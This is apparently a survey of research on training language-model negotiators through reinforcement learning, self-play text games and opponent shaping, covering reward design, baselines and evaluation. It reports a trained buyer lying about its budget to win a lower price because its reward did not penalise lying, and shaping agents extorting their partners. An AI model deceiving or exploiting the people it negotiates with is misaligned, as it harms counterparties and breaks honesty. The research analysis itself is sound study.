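These are associations between style and results across only five models, and nobody tested what happens if o3 opens lower. The instructions to all five models also recommended high opening demands and gradual concessions, so the differences reflect how well each model followed this advice as much as how it would bargain without it.

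### A buyer trained against a frozen seller

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. The seller was a frozen copy of the same model, and the environment blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost. The training set had 802 products from Amazon price records, and the test set had another 128.

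For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was

(b − p) / |b − c|,

which is 0.625 in the example with a price of 75. Failing to agree earned 0. When the budget was below the cost, any deal gave a negative reward, so the buyer did best to walk away. Offering more than the budget, or breaking the required format, ended the game with a reward of −1. The researchers trained the buyer with GRPO and used no human examples. Its behaviour went through four phases.

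| Training iterations | Opening offers | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Drop sharply from close to the budget | The buyer gets better prices |
| 12–20 | Reach a low point | Talks drag on and sellers walk away |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | Deals recover |
| 30–60 | Drop again | About 90% end in a deal, after longer talks |

Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, because low offers no longer drove the seller away. But the buyer may also have learned how long this particular seller resists before giving in. Replacing the buyer's messages with bare offers would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report no such test.

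With a budget of $56 for a beauty product, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. With the same budget, the trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, said "I can go no higher", and got the product for $30. This was a lie, since it could have spent another $26, but the reward did not penalise lying.

On the test products, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.766, compared with 0.013 before training and 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, the best of the other models. It closed 92.0% of possible deals, up from 73.4%, and its share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%. Multiplying the deal rate by the surplus share suggests that about 30% of the improvement came from extra deals and about 70% from taking more of the surplus from the seller.

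The researchers then tested the buyer against GPT-5.4 as a seller, which it had not met in training. Its reward fell to 0.408, still more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller. However, it closed only 75.0% of deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91.4%. (The paper also gives 0.408 as its share of the surplus in completed deals, probably by mistake, since a quarter of the negotiations failed. The share should be nearer 0.54.)

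The agent's reward fell to 0.695 against sellers prompted to beg, 0.499 against sellers prompted to insult, and 0.117 against sellers prompted to refuse nearly everything. Against the same sellers, GPT-5.4 earned 0.380, 0.126 and almost exactly zero.

### Imitation and reinforcement pull in opposite directions

Bergemann and colleagues also trained negotiators, with a less encouraging result. They first trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate bargaining sessions that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then trained them with GRPO against a frozen GPT-4.1, randomly assigning the trained model the role of buyer or seller. The held-out opponent was o3-mini.

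Imitation made the models bargain harder. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model raised its share of the surplus in completed deals from 22.4% to 40.8%. Its share also rose against o3-mini, from 11.2% to 36.1%, so the skill carried over to more than one opponent. But the 14-billion-parameter seller closed only 49.3% of worthwhile deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97.3%.

Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The smaller buyer's share fell back to 20.4%, and the larger seller closed 99.0% of deals for about the same share as before any training. Imitation had therefore increased the agents' share but often lowered joint surplus, and reinforcement learning restored the joint surplus by reducing that share.

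After reinforcement learning, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 6.5% of the negotiations where no worthwhile deal existed, compared with 0.25% after imitation alone. The researchers blame the reward. The part that depended on the price was the model's share of the surplus after a profitable deal, and zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss. A seller with a cost of 60 therefore scored the same on this part whether it accepted 50 or refused.

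That explains the bad sales but not all of the lost surplus. After imitation, the smaller buyer closed 69.8% of worthwhile deals with GPT-4.1 and took 40.8% of the surplus in those deals, or 28.5% averaged over all worthwhile deals. After reinforcement learning, it could not have averaged more than 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the quantity that this part of the reward measured, possibly because up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from using the tools correctly and making consistent offers, not from the price. The researchers propose an explicit penalty for losses, which would fix the bad sales but might not recover the lost surplus.

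### Sellers with seven to ten terms to settle

When a contract has several terms, a negotiator can also gain by trading terms that the two sides value differently. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (October 2026) trained sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms. On three to five of them, such as price, the two sides always wanted opposite things. On the rest, each side had its own preferred option, which might or might not conflict with the other's. Neither side knew how much the other cared about each term.

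A program scored the final contract for each side, from 0 for that side's worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The seller's reward was its own score, or −0.3 if there was no deal, minus small penalties for malformed turns and long negotiations. Because even its worst contract was better than no deal, the seller never had to learn when to walk away.

The sellers were four Gemma 4 models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. They trained with GRPO against two frozen buyers, GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of games and GPT-5.5 in the rest. The researchers tried two learning rates, one three times the other, and tested the sellers against two held-out buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, with 1,152 negotiations per seller.

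| Seller's size | Untrained | Low rate, 104 updates | Triple rate, 56 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

The smallest model seemed unable to learn the task at the low rate, but tripling the rate produced a clear gain. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 as a seller and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504. The 12-billion-parameter model already matched both before training and beat them afterwards.

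The source of the seller's gain depended on both learning rate and model size. At the low rate, the buyer's losses equalled 88% of the 12-billion-parameter seller's gain and 93% of the 31-billion-parameter seller's, and the joint score did not clearly change. At triple that rate, the buyer's losses were only about half of the gain, and the joint score rose by 0.035 and 0.042. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller at the low rate improved without causing the buyer a loss on average, but its gain was small.

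Like o3, the larger trained sellers made their demands early. At the triple rate, the 31-billion-parameter model named contract terms in its first message 99.7% of the time, up from 26.0% before training. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller, which improved the most at that rate, did so in only 20.7% of negotiations. The researchers chose to examine early demands after seeing the results and did not test whether they caused the gains.

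The study can't establish how the benefit of training grows with model size, because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each combination of model and learning rate with only one random seed. Their error margins account for which contracts were sampled in testing, but not for variation between training runs. At the low learning rate, the largest model's score rose by 0.056 between updates 56 and 104, which is more than the gap between the 12- and 31-billion-parameter models in any column of the table. The two smaller models also have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and larger models used more computing power per update.

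### When an agent learns its opponent

Suppose a seller can be firm or moderate. A soft buyer gives a firm seller 80% of the surplus, and a stubborn buyer leaves without a deal. Either buyer gives a moderate seller 50%. A seller that trains only with the soft buyer learns to be firm. If it later meets both kinds equally often, it averages 40%, less than the 50% it would get by being moderate. No one could have detected this weakness from its training scores, because they came only from games with the soft buyer.

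Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest seller at ten times the low rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, more than at triple the low rate. But it gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same model family as the training buyers, and nothing against Claude Sonnet 5. When negotiations failed, it had usually repeated its demands to the end without conceding. It also began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate", and 91.6% of them contained stray fragments of code. If GPT-5.6-Terra had been the only test buyer, it would have looked like the best of the small sellers.

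A held-out test can therefore show that a gain doesn't depend entirely on the training opponents. It needs a baseline, however, because a drop in reward may reflect a tougher opponent rather than overfitting. When the seller changed from Qwen3 to GPT-5.4, the buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained lost almost half its reward, but GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by more than half. The trained buyer's advantage over its untrained version shrank only from 0.75 to 0.68, so most of what it had learned carried over.

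How much a good result proves depends on how different the new opponent is. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both come from OpenAI, so a habit that works on both may not work on other companies' models. The begging and insulting sellers had different instructions from the ordinary one but probably used the same underlying model. New topics are a separate test. In used-car sales, which Tabacof and Joglekar had kept out of training, only two of their eight main trained sellers showed a clear improvement, though 128 negotiations each were too few to detect small improvements.

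None of the three studies tested its trained negotiators with people. Language models may share weaknesses that people don't have, such as a reluctance to end a conversation without a deal, and a test against another language model can't reveal that. In Deal or No Deal, practice against a frozen partner did make Lewis and colleagues' agent score worse with people. The held-out models also didn't learn from the trained negotiators, whereas a real supplier who repeatedly loses money to the same opening trick will eventually stop falling for it.

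### Adapting during play

Training gives an agent one policy to use with every opponent, but *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that no single policy for the buyer-seller game is best against all of them. For example, a seller might give a discount only to buyers who use a particular word. Whatever a buyer usually says, some possible seller requires a different word. Real opponents are less peculiar, but when the researchers tested seven prompt styles against each other, including cunning, desperate and fair-minded ones, none was best against all the others.

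Their agent adapts to its opponent without any change to its weights. It plays the same opponent repeatedly, with a seller's cost of 43 and a buyer's budget of 63, so each game has a surplus of 20 to divide. Before each message, a language model reads the earlier games, summarises how the opponent bargains and prepares to imitate it. The agent then generates five strategies, writes a message for each, simulates the rest of the negotiation after each one, and sends the message with the best simulated result. Lewis and colleagues' agent in Deal or No Deal used similar dialogue rollouts, but it simulated a partner that talked as it did rather than the particular opponent it faced.

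Its estimates are only as accurate as its imitation of the opponent. If the imitation's probabilities for the opponent's replies are off by at most εₕ at turn h, the predicted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is off by at most the sum of the εₕ over the opponent's remaining turns. With five replies to come and an error of at most 0.02 in each, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value.

The opponent was usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had the earlier games in memory, so its behaviour could change even though its weights did not. Just showing an agent the record of past games rarely helped. Simulation improved the agent more than any other method tested on Gemini. Results with other models varied widely. On the paper's scale, Qwen3 gained 18.5 as a seller, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.8, with an uncertainty of 2.1.

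As in any game over one price, better terms for the agent meant worse terms for its opponent. In a second game, players traded resources they valued differently, and their combined result was highest when both sides used simulation.

A trained negotiator does most of its computation before the first sale and can then answer with a single call to the model. Simulation needs new computation for every message, and playing out five conversations of up to eight more turns takes as many as 40 calls. In a one-off sale, it also starts with little information about how the opponent behaves. But it can respond when a familiar opponent changes tactics, which a fixed policy can do only if its training included something similar.

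A cheaper way to guide a model during play is to tell it how its deals will be judged. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, wrote a scoring formula into the buyer's prompt:

MERIT = 1.01 · (b − p)/(b − c) + 0.88 · (a − p)/(a − c) + 1.10 · s,

where a is the seller's first asking price and s measures how similar the purchased product is to the one the buyer wanted. The first term is the buyer's share of the surplus, and the second is how far it brought the price down towards the seller's cost. The researchers chose the weights to fit the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. The formula predicted these choices better than profit alone, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

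When the prompt includes the scoring formula, a buyer begins to estimate the seller's hidden cost, because it needs that cost to calculate its score. In single-product tests against DeepSeek-V3.2, six models averaged 1.75 with the formula and 1.58 when told only to reason before acting. They averaged 1.00 with a fixed schedule that raised their offers from 50% to 100% of the budget, because only 36.2% of those negotiations ended in a deal. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with the fixed schedule than with the formula.

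A prompt that explains the scoring can be expected to raise the score, so the comparison is somewhat circular, although the researchers report consistent results for prices and profits. The formula also strongly favours closing a deal. If the seller first asks 120 in the example with a cost of 60 and a budget of 100, buying the right product for 75 scores 2.40. Paying the full 100 for it leaves the buyer no surplus but still scores 1.40.

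Oh and colleagues also compared prompting with training on the same model, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b. They fine-tuned it on the negotiations that people had preferred, all between GPT and Gemini models, and tested it against a new opponent, DeepSeek-V3.2. When only one product was for sale, the fine-tuned model scored 1.33, no better than the model that only reasoned before acting, while putting the formula in the prompt raised the score to 1.41. When the buyer could choose between several products, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.99 to 1.46 and the prompt raised it to 1.41.

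## Language models that train by playing text games against themselves

Most of the price and contract negotiators practised against a frozen opponent, but a language model can also practise against itself, as DORA did in Diplomacy. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on three small text games. They were more interested in reasoning than in the games, so they tested the models mainly on mathematics and science questions.

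### A negotiation with a winner and a loser

The three games, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation, come from *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of competitive text games. In Kuhn Poker, each player holds one card from a three-card deck and decides whether to bet. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources such as wheat and wood, to which each assigns private values, and the player whose resources end up worth more wins. In every game the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0.

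This scoring removes most of the reasons to bargain. Suppose one player has wheat it values at 5 and the other has wood it values at 6, but the first values the wood at 9 and the second values the wheat at 8. If they swap, the first gains 4 and the second gains 2, so in ordinary bargaining both should accept. Here the swap moves the first player 2 points closer to winning, so the second should refuse if it knows the first player's values. Trades still happen because the values are private and players misjudge them. But no trade can help both sides to win, failing to agree is not a shared loss, and a player who honestly reveals what it wants mostly helps its opponent.

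### One training step

The same model plays both sides of each game, with a prompt that tells it which role it has. On every turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, one role receives the reward R and the other receives −R. For each game and each role, the training program keeps a separate baseline b, a running average of past rewards. It updates the baseline and then calculates the advantage:

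b becomes 0.95b + 0.05R, and A = R − b.

The same advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that role. Training runs for 400 steps, with 128 samples per step and no KL penalty.

The roles need separate baselines because one role often has an advantage. By the end of training, the first player won 62.4% of self-play games and the second 37.6%, so their average rewards were about 0.25 and −0.25. A shared baseline would stay near zero because the two rewards always cancel. First-player wins would count 1 and losses −1, and since wins are more common, the updates would on balance favour whatever the model wrote as first player, good or bad, and penalise whatever it wrote as second player. With separate baselines, a first-player win counts 0.75 and a loss −1.25, which average out to zero given how often each occurs.

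A shared baseline makes the updates noisy, because a batch contains only a few of the responses the model might have written and the errors don't cancel. Over an unlimited number of games it would do no harm, since a baseline that doesn't depend on the player's own actions leaves the average update unchanged, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *GAMESMITH*.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a model with no baseline, which in a zero-sum game is almost the same as a shared one. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters of reasoning to little more than a bare move such as "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With separate baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The researchers attribute the failure to noisy updates, but noise alone doesn't explain why the model stopped reasoning instead of failing in some other way. Perhaps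 such small games offer little reward for long explanations, so the model drops them once training becomes unstable.

### Self-play against fixed opponents

To find out whether the improving opponent mattered, the researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, at Kuhn Poker against different opponents.

| Opponent in training | Average on eight reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.0% |
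| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4% |
| Itself | 43.4% |

The model that trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16 but 62.5% at step 384. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that it was exploiting a static opponent, but any successful training would raise the win rate. Their self-play model's win rate against a related Gemini model also rose, from 12.5% to 67.4%. The reasoning scores are better evidence that self-play taught the model something more general.

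Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *MARSHAL*, a self-play project that adds cooperative games. Training against a search program made their model better at tic-tac-toe than self-play did, but worse at most other games. A model that trained at Kuhn Poker against a perfect equilibrium player scored zero, the worst result observed, at every other game. It may have lost the ability to follow the other games' rules, as well as having learned too narrow a strategy.

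A useful opponent must also be one the model sometimes beats. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, had a model collect training games by playing a random player, a copy of itself and search programs of six strengths. The model won 56.6% of games against the random player and 5.4% against the strongest program. Self-play gave the most even mix of good and bad moves and the best results after training, including a 54.8% win rate against GPT-4 across six games. When the researchers duplicated examples from one of the search programs until the mix matched self-play's, the model got worse, so the examples need variety as well as balance.

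### From games to mathematics

Training on all three games improved every model that Liu, Yu and colleagues tried. The table compares this method with imitating 25,000 winning game records from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
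| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Training the smallest model to imitate twice as many game records did not help it. Its advantage from self-play held up across three random seeds. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems brought the same model to 46.0%, and self-play did nearly as well even though the games contained no mathematics problems. Self-play after the mathematics training raised the score to 47.9%.

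It is less clear how much of this gain is new reasoning ability. Base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained the most, while the two models in the table that had already been trained to do so gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The average game lasted 1.7 moves at the start, probably because the model kept breaking the rules, and 9.6 by the end. A model that learns to follow a format and finish its answers will score better on many tests. But the models that practised against fixed opponents also had to learn the format, and their scores didn't rise, so learning the format can't easily explain the whole gain.

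The researchers also had GPT-4.1 label the model's reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Case-by-case reasoning was therefore common in both settings, but this doesn't show that the model learned it from poker.

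### Negotiation with unfamiliar partners

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested negotiation against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which was not a training partner, but only with the win-or-lose scoring. The base model won 15.6% of these games before any game training, the model trained on all three games won 33.2%, and a model trained on negotiation alone won 39.1%. An instruction-tuned version of the same base model won 46.2% without game training. In a harder version of the game with eight resources, the model trained on all three games won 31.0%, compared with 5.5% for the base model.

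These results show some skill at competitive trading against one unfamiliar model. None of the tests involved people or a game in which both sides could gain, so the results can't show whether the model would find a trade that also helps its partner. Liao and colleagues came closer to answering that by testing self-play with people under cooperative and mixed-motive rewards.

### MARSHAL: credit for each turn, and cooperative games

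SPIRAL gives every turn in a game the same credit. That is crude in a game such as Hanabi, where players earn a shared point each time they play a card successfully. Yuan and colleagues instead credit a turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards. If r₁ to r_K are the rewards at a player's K turns, the advantage of turn k is

Aₖ = (rₖ + … + r_K) − the average of all such sums for that role.

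If a player's four turns bring rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, whole-game credit gives each turn 2. The new rule gives them 2, 1, 1 and 0 before subtracting the average, so the last turn gets no credit for cards already played. A drawback is that it subtracts the same average from every turn, so late turns tend to look worse than early ones just because fewer points remain.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi. Its scores also rose at two games it had not trained on, by 28.7% at Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% at a harder version of Hanabi. When the researchers used SPIRAL's baselines on the same three games, the model scored 24.9 instead of 54.3 at the small version of Hanabi, but slightly higher at Kuhn Poker.

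This fits the theory, since poker gives a reward only at the end of the game and every turn gets nearly the same credit under either method. But the Leduc score was far lower with SPIRAL's baselines, 6.1 instead of 54.6, and credit for individual turns can't easily explain that. The Hanabi scores also come from games between copies of the same model, not from cross-play.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the model in systems where several models answer questions together. Its average rose from 72.5% to 76.0% in MAD, where models debate the answer, and from 79.1% to 82.2% in AutoGen, where they cooperate. When the model answered alone, its average rose from 60.7% to 62.8%, slightly below the 63.8% of a SPIRAL model. The largest reported gain, 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three of 30 questions.

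Without Hanabi in training, the model scored 80.3% in AutoGen and 75.2% in MAD. The larger drop in AutoGen, the cooperative system, suggests that the model learns something from cooperative games that it doesn't learn from competitive ones, though both differences are small. MARSHAL included no negotiation game, so its results provide little evidence about bargaining.

### When every game ends the same way

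Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Impasse* that self-play in games with free conversation can settle into a routine in which almost every game has the same result. Separate baselines don't prevent this. If nearly all games are draws, for example, the advantages approach zero and learning stops, even if both sides are playing badly. This differs from cycling, in which the players keep changing without getting stronger. In the paper's negotiation runs, games grew longer and training rewards rose, but the model's win rate against a fixed Gemini opponent fell.

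A stable average reward can mean either that a model has stalled or that it has mastered the game. The remedy, called DEPT, therefore also looks at how varied the results are. If p is the share of games with each result (win, draw or loss), the match entropy is

H = −Σ p log p / log 3,

which is 1 when all three are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way. DEPT also keeps a fast baseline, which follows recent rewards, and a slow one, which changes gradually. A small gap between them means that average rewards have stopped changing. The strength of the correction is

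λ = (1 − tanh|b_fast − b_slow|) · √(1 − H).

As λ approaches 1, DEPT shifts from the usual baseline towards the highest past value of the fast baseline for games with the most common result, and towards the lowest past value for all other games. Suppose 98% of games are draws, wins and losses make up 1% each, both baselines are at 0, and the fast one has ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. λ is then about 0.95, so the advantage of a draw is −0.38 instead of 0, and that of a rare win is 1.38 instead of 1. Training therefore moves the model away from its usual play and towards the moves that led to the rare win.

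This lets training change the model again, but not necessarily for the better. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, and DEPT's formula can't distinguish their success from a stall. This limitation matters less in open-ended negotiation, where a small model is unlikely to play near-perfectly.

The researchers trained models on the five-resource version of TextArena's negotiation game. They report that SPIRAL's version had only two resources, although Liu, Yu and colleagues describe five. The table shows average win rates against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models, none of which were used in training. Draws do not count as wins.

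| Training method | 4B model | 8B model | 4B, random values | 8B, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| SPIRAL | 16.8% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 6.5% |
| MARSHAL | 20.7% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| DEPT | 32.4% | 31.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% |

Wang and colleagues reported the older methods at their best point in training and DEPT at the end, so the comparison in the standard game isn't biased towards DEPT. But the resources in that game always have the same order of value, so a model can learn that ore is worth more than wheat. When the values were random and the games shorter, DEPT's win rates fell by about half. The smaller model then did hardly better than one trained with ordinary GRPO, which had a win rate of 14.5%. Much of what it had learned probably applied only to the values it had trained on.

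DEPT also raised the 4B model's average on reasoning tests from 31.1% to 38.7%, compared with 34.7% for SPIRAL in the same study.

### GameSmith: a supply of new games

Giving a model more games can also keep it from settling into a routine. Li, Zhang and colleagues built GameSmith, in which one language model designs new games and another writes the code. The code must fit one of three templates, based on SPIRAL's games, that fix how the game assigns rewards and hides information. A third model implements the same rules without seeing the original code, and GameSmith rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. GameSmith produced 26 new games, which together with the three originals gave 336 variants.

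With so many variants, the model plays each one too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to be accurate. GameSmith therefore plays each sampled variant five times per step. The baseline for one attempt combines the average of the other four, ȳ, with a prediction m based on similar variants:

b = (4ȳ + 4m) / 8.

If the other four attempts averaged 0.5 and the prediction was −0.1, the baseline is 0.2.

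GameSmith first trains the model to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then trains it through self-play. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning tests.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitation, reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| Imitation, GameSmith's games | 62.5% |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's baselines | 62.7% |
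| The same, then self-play with GameSmith's baseline | 64.9% |

Of the 19.4 points gained, 17.0 came from imitating the larger model and only 2.4 from self-play. Imitating the same games with the reasoning removed lowered the average to 28.8%, so the model benefited from the larger model's explanations as well as its moves. With the same amount of training data, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. But the advantage of games over other reasoning data was small, and for Mistral-Nemo, one of the four models tested, non-game problems worked better by 5.8 points.

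The negotiation template lets a language model invent new resources and rules, but it still scores every game as zero-sum.

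## Training negotiators to account for the other side's learning

In a mixed-motive game, two agents that each maximise their own reward can finish training worse off than they began. The standard example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

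### Why two learners end up defecting

Suppose the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The first player's average score per round is

1 + 4q − p − pq.

The slope of the first player's expected score in p is −(1 + q), which is negative for every q, so the first player always gains by cooperating less, and so does the second. If both start by cooperating half the time, they average 2.25 points each. Both then learn to defect and end up with 1 point each.

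Always cooperating doesn't solve this, because a partner who always defects would score 50 points over ten rounds and leave the cooperator with nothing. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is much harder to exploit. The same defector scores only 14 against it, while a steady cooperator scores 30. (A player who knows which round is the last can defect there and score 32.)

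Agents trained to maximise their own reward seldom learn tit-for-tat. Returning a favour immediately lowers an agent's score, and it benefits the agent only if the other player responds by cooperating more.

### Shaping the other side's next update

An ordinary learner treats the other policy as fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable parameters of the two policies and V₁ is the first player's expected reward, it changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Opponent shaping trains an agent to allow for how its own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, LOLA, which raises

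V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the other player's next learning step, and η sets its size. The other player's reward V₂ also depends on θ₁, so the first player can influence the direction of that step.

For example, suppose the first player copies the other's last move with probability r and otherwise defects, while the second still cooperates with probability q. In a long game, the second player averages 1 + (4r − 1)q − rq² points per round. At q = 0.5, the slope of this average in q is 3r − 1, so the second player learns to cooperate more if r is above 1/3 and less if it is below.

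An ordinary learner in the first seat ignores this. With q fixed at 0.5, its score falls by 0.75 for each unit of r, so it copies less and less until both players defect. For a LOLA learner at r = 0.5, the slope is −0.75 + 9η, because each unit of r also adds 3η to the other player's next step towards cooperation, and each unit of the other's cooperation is worth 3 points. The LOLA learner therefore copies more if η is above about 0.083.

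Foerster and colleagues scored mutual cooperation as −1 per round and mutual defection as −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When one of each kind played together, the LOLA learner did better, scoring −1.28 to the ordinary learner's −1.54.

A shaping agent can gain a much larger advantage. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a two-billion-parameter language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after 100 rounds, so its reward included the effects of its play on its partner's learning. The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners averaged 1.00 each. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs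 so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, every run ended in cooperation. Shaping thus helps an agent increase its own reward, whether or not the resulting deal is fair.

The mix of training partners also affects whether shaping leads to cooperation. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), shaping agents extort ordinary learners but move towards cooperation when they meet each other. Shaping agents that trained only with each other never stopped defecting, because alternatives to defection were rewarding only when ordinary learners were present.

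Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to cooperate without any shaping term. The agents, which could remember the whole game, played half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They weren't told which they were facing, so they had to work it out during play and adapt. Adapting made them open to extortion, and when two such agents tried to extort each other, both gradually became more cooperative. They defected if the researchers identified the partner in advance or removed the fixed strategies. The experiments covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, but training against varied partners is easier to apply to language models than LOLA is.

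### Advantage Alignment

LOLA needs the other player's parameters, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) avoided simulating the other player's update by assuming that the other player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the reward it expects from that action. An agent can then influence the other player's choices by changing those rewards.

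Under this assumption, shaping only requires a change to the advantage in an ordinary policy gradient. At round t, the agent uses

A₁(t) + βγ · S · A₂(t), where S = Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k.

A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, γ is a discount that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the shaping term. S is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected.

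Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If recent rounds have gone well and S = 2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, and training makes the move more likely. If they have gone badly and S = −2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 − 1.8 = −2.3, and training makes the move less likely. The adjustment has the opposite sign for moves that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns to return favours and punish bad treatment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

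They also proved that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. Two agents that always defect would therefore keep defecting, so the method needs some cooperation in the starting policy. For more than two players, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that sums the term over all the other players.

The training program must know both sides' rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them. This is a problem for an agent that must keep learning among strangers. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce an agent's policy updates using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. The resulting rule had the highest average score in a tournament of five small games. But when the rule was trained against copies of itself, the researchers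 gave both copies their average score, which built some of its cooperation into the objective.

### Three dilemmas for language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and tested it on three games of ten rounds each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they labelled the moves A and B so that the models couldn't recognise the game.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a player. Both know all the values, and without exchanging messages, each states how many items it wants. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

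Trust-and-Split also lets players exchange messages. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and they split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. A player with rock doesn't know whether the other holds paper or scissors, so the players have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Each sends one message, then both request coins at the same time. After each round, both players see the hands and requests, which exposes any lie.

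If the players always give all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand, that player scores 100 points and the other scores 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Ordinary self-play with GRPO made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models play greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated somewhat at first and then stopped. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to tell the truth about their hands but then ask for all the coins.

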